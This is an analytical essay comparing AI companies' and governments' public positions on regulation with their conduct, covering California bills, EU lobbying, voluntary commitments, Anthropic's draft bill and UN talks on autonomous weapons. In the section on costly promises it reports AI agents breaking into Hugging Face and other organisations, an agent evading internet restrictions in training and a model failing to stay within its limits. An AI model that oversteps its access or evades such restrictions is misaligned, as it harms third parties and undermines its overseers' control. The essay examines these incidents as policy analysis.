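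OpenAI later changed its position. In its public policy agenda, it supports efforts by states to align around SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Supporting a law already in force is easier than supporting a bill that might fail, and a company may praise a moderate law to discourage stricter ones. Still, this support clearly departs from the 2024 letter, in which OpenAI wanted states to leave this subject alone. There is less on record about Google's and Meta's positions on SB 53 than on SB 1047, so SB 53 is of little use for judging them.

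### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. A month later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing what the company had asked of European officials in 2022, which the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. In a seven-page white paper, OpenAI made four main requests about the draft AI Act:

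- general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" by default;
- legislators should drop an amendment that would have put systems in that category if their text or images could pass for human work, and rely on labelling instead;
- developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment;
- minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, should be exempt from the strictest rules.

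The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and contained an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures to politicians but rejected proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

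OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goal. A spokesperson added that the company had supported a later decision to put powerful general-purpose models in their own category, with fewer duties.

The contradiction is smaller than it first looks. The requests came several months before Altman's speeches, and someone can want licences for the most powerful systems without thinking GPT-3 should face the same rules as software that selects job applicants. The request about updates is a reasonable argument for flexibility, and the white paper named particular clauses, which the letter on SB 1047 did not. But an official who knew about an earlier meeting said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In May 2023, during his tour, Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe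 if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark.

Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on companies that used AI for a high-risk purpose, rather than on those that built the general-purpose model. So Chander's remark doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from research on regulation that a rule may match a group's preferences without the group having captured the regulator. They examined 2,664 public comments on American AI policy and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. They saw little sign that such comments alone let industry dominate with technical information. But studies of public comments can't detect influence through documents like OpenAI's white paper, which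 became public only because a journalist requested it.

### What business associations wrote and what they ticked

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, published in September 2026) compared organisations' free-text statements with their survey answers in the European Commission's consultation on AI rules, which ran in several rounds from 2020 to 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both a free text and answers to a survey about safety, rights and whether AI systems can explain their decisions. A language model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about the same three subjects.

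The researchers then standardised both sets of scores and subtracted the survey score from the text score. A difference of zero means an organisation scored equally high on both, relative to the others. Business associations averaged +1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.33, so they expressed considerably more concern in their texts than in their survey answers. Public authorities averaged −0.70. The averages for campaign groups, academics and citizens were slightly below zero, but not clearly different from it.

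Batzdorfer and Santagiustina treat this gap as a pattern in how different institutions communicate, and say that it doesn't measure strategic intent. They decline to conclude that it shows anyone saying one thing to the public and another in private, though it looks that way. Associations may, for example, write in a different style or understand the survey questions differently. There were also only 38 associations.

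The text measure is weak as well. The language model scored each document almost identically on repeated readings, but its scores barely correlated with the survey results. The correlation for safety was 0.03, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and the highest of the three correlations was 0.18. The model was told to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the organisation was. An association could therefore be candid in both and still score high on the text measure and low on the survey, for example if it discussed safety at length to argue that existing law already dealt with it.

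The study is also hard to use for the consistency test. It doesn't compare what associations tell the public with what their lobbyists tell officials, because both the text and the survey went to the Commission. It also reports averages for groups, so it can't show whether any particular AI company was consistent.

### How companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic comparison of promises and conduct. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

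The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security for its weights could still score zero if it didn't want to describe that security. The researchers recommend that companies making public promises also disclose how they keep them, in a form that others can verify. Without that disclosure, secrecy may lower a company's score and good publicity may raise it.

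OpenAI's top score also complicates the critics' account of SB 1047. If the company was already doing most of what it had promised, a law that copied those promises would have required little change, and OpenAI had less reason than most to fear enforcement. Either it objected to state regulation and the bill's additions, or it wanted to remain free to stop keeping its promises later. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers a period when most of the promises were still easy to keep.

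### Promises that became expensive

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

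To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly and introduced safety roadmaps and regular risk reports in the same document. But the exception removes most of the pledge's value, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Its defenders can reply that nobody is safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. Someone who holds that view should support a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic proposed one four months later.

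The same month, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company had refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons from a military contract. So within a few weeks, Anthropic kept one expensive promise and dropped another. Limits on particular uses may be easier for a company to keep than a promise to stop developing its main product.

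Several companies then paused some of their work, though no formal pledge clearly required it. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

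In September an OpenAI agent evaded a restriction on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

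Withholding a finished product costs a company more than postponing a training run, because competitors can take its customers. The shelving is therefore better evidence of restraint than the August pause, after which OpenAI resumed training and released GPT-6 Astra within a week. But neither company was acting freely. A senator had opened an investigation of OpenAI, the U.S. government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that cared only about money might also stop a system that keeps breaking into other people's computers, because each incident invites lawsuits and makes a government order more likely.

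Companies' willingness to disclose bad news is also evidence about their motives. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI may have been investigating before it said anything. But if outsiders learn of incidents only when journalists find them, they can't tell whether a pause was a proportionate response.

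Meta also claims to have held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg said so in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), while suggesting that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. The claim therefore also served his argument that companies can manage without outside limits.

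Anthropic committed to less in its formal policy in August than it had in January, but it still paused some of its work. The pause is mildly reassuring about the company's conduct. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its old pledge to stop development, because the company stopped only particular activities for a few weeks.

### The White House accord and the companies' own proposals

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing an accord on advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the accord has no legal force, while the same companies face fines in the EU. Companies with very different views on regulation signed the same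 text, so signing it is almost no evidence of a company's motive. Their later actions, including how independent an auditor each of them appoints, will be better evidence.

OpenAI had already said that voluntary promises were not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. He wanted the law to include common testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, and to "evolve as the technology does", which is close to an adaptable binding rule. OpenAI said it would support state laws until Congress acted, and it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support.

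NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four. The company said a recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider. That is a good reason to change one's mind, and someone who sincerely thought binding rules were premature in 2024 might well think they are due in 2026.

The timing weakens the evidence, however. The announcement came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Newsom signed two of the four bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them, so its support for those two can't have made much difference. OpenAI's message had also changed before, in the other direction. In March 2025, soon after a new administration took office, Axios (2025) observed that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with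 China. Growing AI capability can explain why OpenAI asked for rules in 2023 and again in 2026, but it can't explain why the company was less keen in 2025, when AI was no less capable than in 2023.

Anthropic's timing is better. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. A year later, before the summer's break-ins became public, the company published a framework for federal law. The framework would require testing, at least one independent evaluator and strong security. Quartz (2026) reports that it also included fines tied to worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

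The companies differ most over who could stop a release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five of them:

- Anthropic proposed a new agency with the power to test advanced models and block dangerous ones.
- OpenAI wanted the existing federal centre to become the government's main testing body, but didn't say whether it should be able to halt a release.
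- Google proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models before a major release. Auditors would start by checking whether a company had followed its own procedures.
- Microsoft's proposal dates from 2023 and includes licences for advanced models and for the data centres that train them.
- Meta rejected review before release. It offered the government partly trained models and technical staff while training was still under way, and said that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead.

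Google's plan would write some of its voluntary practices into law, but on terms that favour Google. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own rules, a company with undemanding rules will pass. Google could defend this as a first stage that regulators would tighten once they had experience, a standard argument for flexibility. A date or condition for the next stage would be the sign that Google is sincere.

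Meta's statement doesn't mention outside audits, although the company has since signed an accord that calls for an outside auditor. Meta has been fairly open about its opposition to binding rules. It says publicly that it doesn't want the government to review models before release, and it has spent heavily on politics in support of its views. Even if its position is dangerous, Meta argues for it in its own name and isn't hiding behind a trade association. Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the 2026 elections, according to a journalist quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The company may have changed its mind or decided that the money was doing no good.

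### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Observers could then compare the company's public proposals with the legal text it was circulating privately. Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, but the two differ in several places. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, responded to criticism in a long public statement.

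| | Public proposals | Draft bill | Cimino's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | A new agency could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent | The power to halt a model needs protection against abuse |
| Evaluators | Safeguards for independence, including random assignment | Companies could pay evaluators, if the payment didn't depend on the result | Anthropic is still working out how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators |
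| State laws | No override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Anthropic will revise the text to leave states a larger role |

The draft's threshold for danger drew the most attention. A court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

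Anthropic's numbers follow earlier legislation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the language mirrors California's laws, including SB 53, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, all current US bills define catastrophe by similar figures. But SB 53 uses them to specify the risks that companies must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A figure that works for planning and reporting may be much too high for intervention, especially if officials must also show that the disaster is imminent.

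Mowshowitz argued that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, and that any reasonable law would require a company to report such an event. According to Cimino, the draft does require a report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, so the high threshold would mainly have limited the power to block. Cimino also pointed out that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement but still considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, which was then before the House of Representatives.

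The clause on other agencies is harder to explain as a safety measure. It would forbid any other federal department or official from suspending a model's development or use. The federal government had done roughly that to Anthropic in June, so the company had a direct interest in preventing a repeat. Anthropic could fairly argue that a court is a better judge than an angry official. Cimino said that the draft left the government's other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with press accounts of the clause.

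Anthropic departed most clearly from its earlier words on preemption. In June it said Congress should not override state law without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today" (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Cimino admitted that the draft's wording needed to match the framework better. He said some members of Congress would reject any bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere, so a company that wanted a law had to offer them something.

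Preemption can outweigh a bill's other merits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called an earlier federal draft from two members of Congress the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI. But he judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. He was kinder to Anthropic's draft, which CNA quotes him as calling "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

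These judgements depend on what the draft is compared with. Compared with having no federal law, it is a demanding proposal, since it would expose Anthropic to mandatory evaluation and a possible court order. But the already proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. A company that expected such a law to pass might offer a milder one to avoid it. Cimino answers that the draft was a starting point for discussion and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulating a bill doesn't offer its ideal version, but he concluded that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he now found unacceptable.

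Anthropic's next draft should help show whether its proposal was sincere. If the company adds random assignment of evaluators and narrows the override of state law, as Cimino suggested it might, the October text probably expressed a sincere proposal badly. If it includes those changes in its public statements but not in the text it gives legislators, the critics will have a much stronger case.

### Are the companies seeking protection from competitors?

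Critics close to the White House argue that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. Economists would call such rules a *moat*, a barrier that keeps competitors out. The theory is plausible because many compliance costs don't grow with company size. Suppose an evaluation programme costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 4% for one that brings in $500 million.

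OpenAI replied that a national law should cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and should not restrict open models. Similarly, SB 53 places its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Under such a law, most start-ups would have no compliance costs, and the largest new duties would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and their biggest competitors.

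This answers the charge for small companies. It is less convincing for a developer close to catching up with the leaders, because the law would start to apply to that developer just as it became a serious threat to them. Capability thresholds could have this effect too, since a small company may train a very capable model. The danger would be greater under Google's plan if the largest companies funded the new body and controlled how it certified models. Legislators could reduce the danger by phasing in duties, subsidising evaluations for smaller developers and keeping companies out of the body's decisions. If a company opposed all these measures, that would be good evidence for the critics.

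The charge of seeking a moat also conflicts with the charge of safety-washing. A safety-washing company wants to avoid constraints, while a company seeking a moat wants a real constraint because it will hurt rivals more. Critics who make both charges have to show that the rule would be hard on rivals but easy on the company, for example because a clause lets large developers choose friendly evaluators or overrides stricter state laws. This evidence has to come from the text of the bill, since a general suspicion of large companies fits both charges equally well.

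The accusers also have interests. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws and prefers voluntary accords, and companies that trail the leaders would like to avoid the cost of new rules. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI expect to gain from regulation, a legislature may still want the rules they propose. In that case, it should look more closely at who would have to comply, and at what cost, than at the companies' motives.

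### The companies compared

Nobody has offered these companies SB 1047 again with only its updating procedure improved, or a strict rule that would take effect once named competitors accepted it. The table therefore covers five tests for which at least two of the companies have some record. It includes the promises to admit resident evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026. A blank cell means the record is too thin to judge.

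| Company | Accepts codification of its promises | Says the same to every audience | Keeps promises or holds back when it is costly | Lets outsiders check | Accepts limits on itself as well as rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 outright; called for binding federal rules in 2026 | Mixed: its enthusiasm for regulation has varied with the political climate | Paused training and shelved a model, under heavy outside pressure | Promised resident evaluators | Yes, in its 2026 proposals |
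| Anthropic | Sought a weaker SB 1047, then judged it worthwhile; endorsed SB 53 | Mixed: its draft bill was weaker than its public proposals | Mixed: refused a military customer's terms, dropped its pause pledge, later paused some work | Promised resident evaluators | Yes, though its draft would shield it from other agencies |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047; proposes audits against a company's own procedures | | | | |
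| Meta | Opposed SB 1047, partly over liability it had never accepted | Openly opposes review before release | Delayed a model, by its own account | Offers the government early access to models | |
| Microsoft | | Mixed: proposed licences in 2023 after seeking lighter EU duties for model developers | | | Yes, in its 2023 licensing proposal |
| xAI | Its chief executive supported SB 1047 | | | | |

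## What do governments' records on autonomous weapons show?

Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. No other proposed AI red line has such a long international record. Several governments have dealt with both nonbinding and binding versions of this red line.

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), provisionally covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone is not an autonomous weapon when a soldier steers it by remote control and decides what it hits. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

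The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, who was speaking at a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on rules. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

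The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union, take part in the debate, and blocked the agenda. The conference never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally, according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Diplomats therefore spent the week on the wording of a mandate for further talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that wording changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

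| Stage | What the mandate would have told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or only "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or only an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
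| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol, but the member states would again have to agree by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews). The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

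Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they count different things. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the group also counts 130 supporters worldwide. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had found only 66 CCW members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The October vote produced the highest figure, but a government risks little by voting for a nonbinding resolution.

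News reports disagree about the positions of even well-known governments. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report, says that Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France and Germany may have said both things at different points in the week.

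### The American position since 2017

Under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the United States has given much the same reason for opposing a treaty. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the expert group's first meeting, called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The United States (2018) then described its safeguards under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. The directive is meant to reduce unintended attacks and let personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

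American diplomats have also offered nonbinding alternatives. They proposed a code of conduct in December 2021, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as nonbinding principles and best practices drawn from Pentagon policy. The department said then that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, because states still disagreed about basic questions.

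The declaration is weak evidence of American motives. It was based on existing Pentagon policy, so the United States gave up almost nothing by announcing it. A government that sincerely preferred flexible rules would have had reason to offer its own practice as a model, but so would a safety-washing government that wanted praise for something it already did.

The United States has changed its votes more than its reasoning. In 2023 it voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed the need to address the concerns they raise. In 2024 it neither voted against a second resolution nor abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). By October 2026 it was voting against such resolutions. The 2026 text differed in calling for negotiations, but it was still nonbinding. The United States and China also declined to join a nonbinding declaration that 35 states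 supported at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

In 2023 the American record fitted both safety-washing and a principled preference for flexible rules, because the government endorsed nonbinding texts while resisting a treaty. Its 2026 vote fits safety-washing less well, because voting in a minority of five with Russia and North Korea was unlikely to improve its reputation. A government that wanted a good reputation without binding rules could have voted with the 163 and still blocked a treaty in Geneva, where it has a veto.

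The United States still says it wants a nonbinding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted by Edwards, it proposed that the expert group spend five more years developing one. It argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules more quickly as technology and military practice changed. But the conference chair had proposed a binding protocol in two years. Even allowing for ratification, the American timetable fits badly with the claim that nonbinding rules are quicker to adopt. Treaties can be updated too if they have annexes that members can change, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

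### Does existing law suffice?

The main American argument is that states already have the rule they need, so better tests or more inspectors would not remove the objection. This differs from arguing that AI is too poorly measured, that definitions will age or that regulators are too weak, which are reasons to wait for a better rule.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to all weapons. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. In 2024 the United States told the UN that this law already supplies the prohibitions and regulations for autonomous weapons, and that states should spell out how it applies. In a 2026 paper, the United States added that nobody has established that such weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and argued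 that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians when used well.

The International Committee of the Red Cross says that humanitarian law doesn't deal sufficiently with the specific risks of autonomous weapons. A commander has to judge the likely civilian harm before an attack, but may have no sound basis for doing so if the weapon will choose its own target hours later. The Red Cross therefore wants a protocol banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target people directly. An American lawyer could answer that using an unpredictable weapon among civilians is already illegal. Much of the dispute is about whether military officers will recognise this without a more explicit rule.

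The argument also weakens the same American paper's claim that a new protocol would soon be out of date. States wrote much of humanitarian law in 1949 and 1977, when nobody was designing weapons that ran on machine learning. If those treaties can still govern such weapons, binding law written in general terms can last for decades.

A government that sincerely relies on existing law should explain in detail what that law requires of autonomous weapons. The United States has done some of this. The United States (2020) urged the experts to clarify the law by looking at how armed forces have used autonomous functions. With several other states, it also submitted draft articles setting out prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law, which took more work than simply objecting to a treaty.

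The United States' conduct in September 2026 fits less well with its claim that existing law is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the experts' report. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also referred only to humanitarian law, where the draft had covered all international law. Predictability matters to the duties that American lawyers say are sufficient, though they could argue that no treaty requires a weapon to be "explainable". A government that trusts existing law also has little reason to leave out the rest of it, such as human rights law.

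Weapons reviews are another relevant record. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results, and few do. But if existing law alone is to govern autonomous weapons, other governments need some way to tell whether a country's army applies it.

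A government could publish its review method, its test conditions, or a full review of an older weapon without revealing its secrets. It could also compare methods with other states. Australia, for example, called weapons reviews "a critical guardrail" at the United Nations in 2023 and offered to host a second expert workshop on reviewing weapons with autonomous functions. Australia also wanted the CCW experts to develop prohibitions based on humanitarian law, so a state can rely on existing law without rejecting new text.

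This argument faces its hardest test when a proposed protocol would only codify existing law. Such a protocol would forbid nothing new, so a state that already obeys the law should find it easy to accept. But in its working paper, the United States warned that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it, and allies fighting together might then have different obligations. Negotiators might also change the law while trying to restate it, or imply that anything they left out was permitted.

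Supporters of a treaty could answer part of this objection by proposing the American draft articles as the text of the protocol. The United States would then know what the prohibitions meant, because it helped write them. A government worried only about bad drafting should be willing to discuss this. If a government refused to be bound by its own account of the law, its only remaining objection would be the problem of separate regimes, and supporters could ask which states would have to join to solve that problem.

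In its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. This position is consistent with believing that the law restricts its use of the models enough, but it also leaves the Pentagon to interpret the law, usually in secret.

### Russia's refusals

Russia's position in 2018 resembled that of the United States. Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018), citing the newspaper *Kommersant*, reported that Russia considered existing international norms sufficient but was ready to accept a nonbinding political declaration, proposed by France and Germany, on the key role of humans in using autonomous weapons.

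Russia has since opposed nonbinding texts too. It voted against the General Assembly resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2026. At the Review Conference it rejected the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the text no longer specified a treaty. It did join the consensus on the experts' report in September, after helping to weaken the report.

A state that refuses both to promise restraint and to accept a rule requiring it isn't safety-washing, because it gains no reputation for restraint. Russia's opposition may be cynical or dangerous, but it is mostly open. Although its representative promised the conference "full, positive and constructive support" on the day Russia blocked the agenda, this probably persuaded no one.

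Diplomats viewed the two main opponents, Russia and the United States, differently. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, says that participants accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith, whereas American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Campaigners blame both countries. Løvold's account shows how hard it is to divide the blame, since most of the late concessions were aimed at both countries, but Løvold describes only Russia as rejecting the 2:00 text. Because Russia refused, the United States did not have to say whether it would accept the word "negotiate".

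### China's support for a narrow ban

China has supported a binding rule, at least on paper. In April 2018 it told the CCW experts that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a position paper the same month, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- they carry enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes at any point in the task;
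- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions or targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and may exceed human expectations.

Together, these conditions exclude almost any weapon an army would want. For example, a swarm of drones that searches a town and attacks anyone who seems to carry a rifle would fall outside the definition if an operator could recall it, or if its software didn't learn in flight. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that kill regardless of their target, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon they can't switch off. A state could therefore support this ban and gain credit for favouring a treaty without changing its military plans.

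A state can therefore endorse a binding rule as positioning, too. Observers have to ask what a rule would stop the state from doing, whatever its legal force. The narrow ban China has endorsed might constrain it less than a detailed nonbinding declaration would.

China could still be sincere in defining autonomous weapons narrowly. Broad definitions can include defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers is narrow, covering lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. In 2022 China also said states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Its sincerity depends partly on whether it would accept meaningful rules for the "acceptable" weapons.

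Other states have worried about narrow definitions in general. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours strong rules, quotes Austria's warning that adopting "a low-quality definition" just to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades.

China abstained on the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2026. A researcher at the French Institute of International Relations described its position to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Yet at the Review Conference a few weeks after the 2026 vote, China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to Antena 3.

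Under the consensus rule, China could expect Russia or the United States to block a protocol, so the second position let it sound favourable without much risk of having to join one. The General Assembly decides by majority, with no veto, so China's abstentions there are better evidence of how far it wants the process to go.

| State | Nonbinding texts | Binding rule on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
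| United States | Proposed a code of conduct in 2021 and its own declaration in 2023; opposed the 2026 resolution but still offers nonbinding rules | Opposes it |
| Russia | Ready to accept a declaration in 2018; has since voted against three resolutions | Opposes it, and opposed a mandate to "negotiate" |
| China | Joined a nonbinding call at the 2023 summit in The Hague, but not the later summit texts; abstained on three resolutions | Has supported banning a very narrow class |

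### The protocol the United States rejected in 2001

Observers can rarely find out whether a government's reasons for rejecting a treaty were true. An older dispute, over biological weapons, is easier to judge in hindsight. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling them but did not provide for inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, member states negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

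On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the protocol, even if it were redrafted. His main reasons were that inspections would not catch cheats, because a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and that they would expose the secrets of American companies and of the government's defences against biological attack.

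The historical evidence available in 2001 supported the first reason. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and then hidden a huge weapons programme, partly in civilian institutes. In Iraq, UN inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol would have given took about four years to get the government to admit to a biological weapons programme. But critics replied that American negotiators had helped to weaken the proposed inspections. Rejecting a text as too weak after helping to weaken it invites suspicion, even if the technical objection is right.

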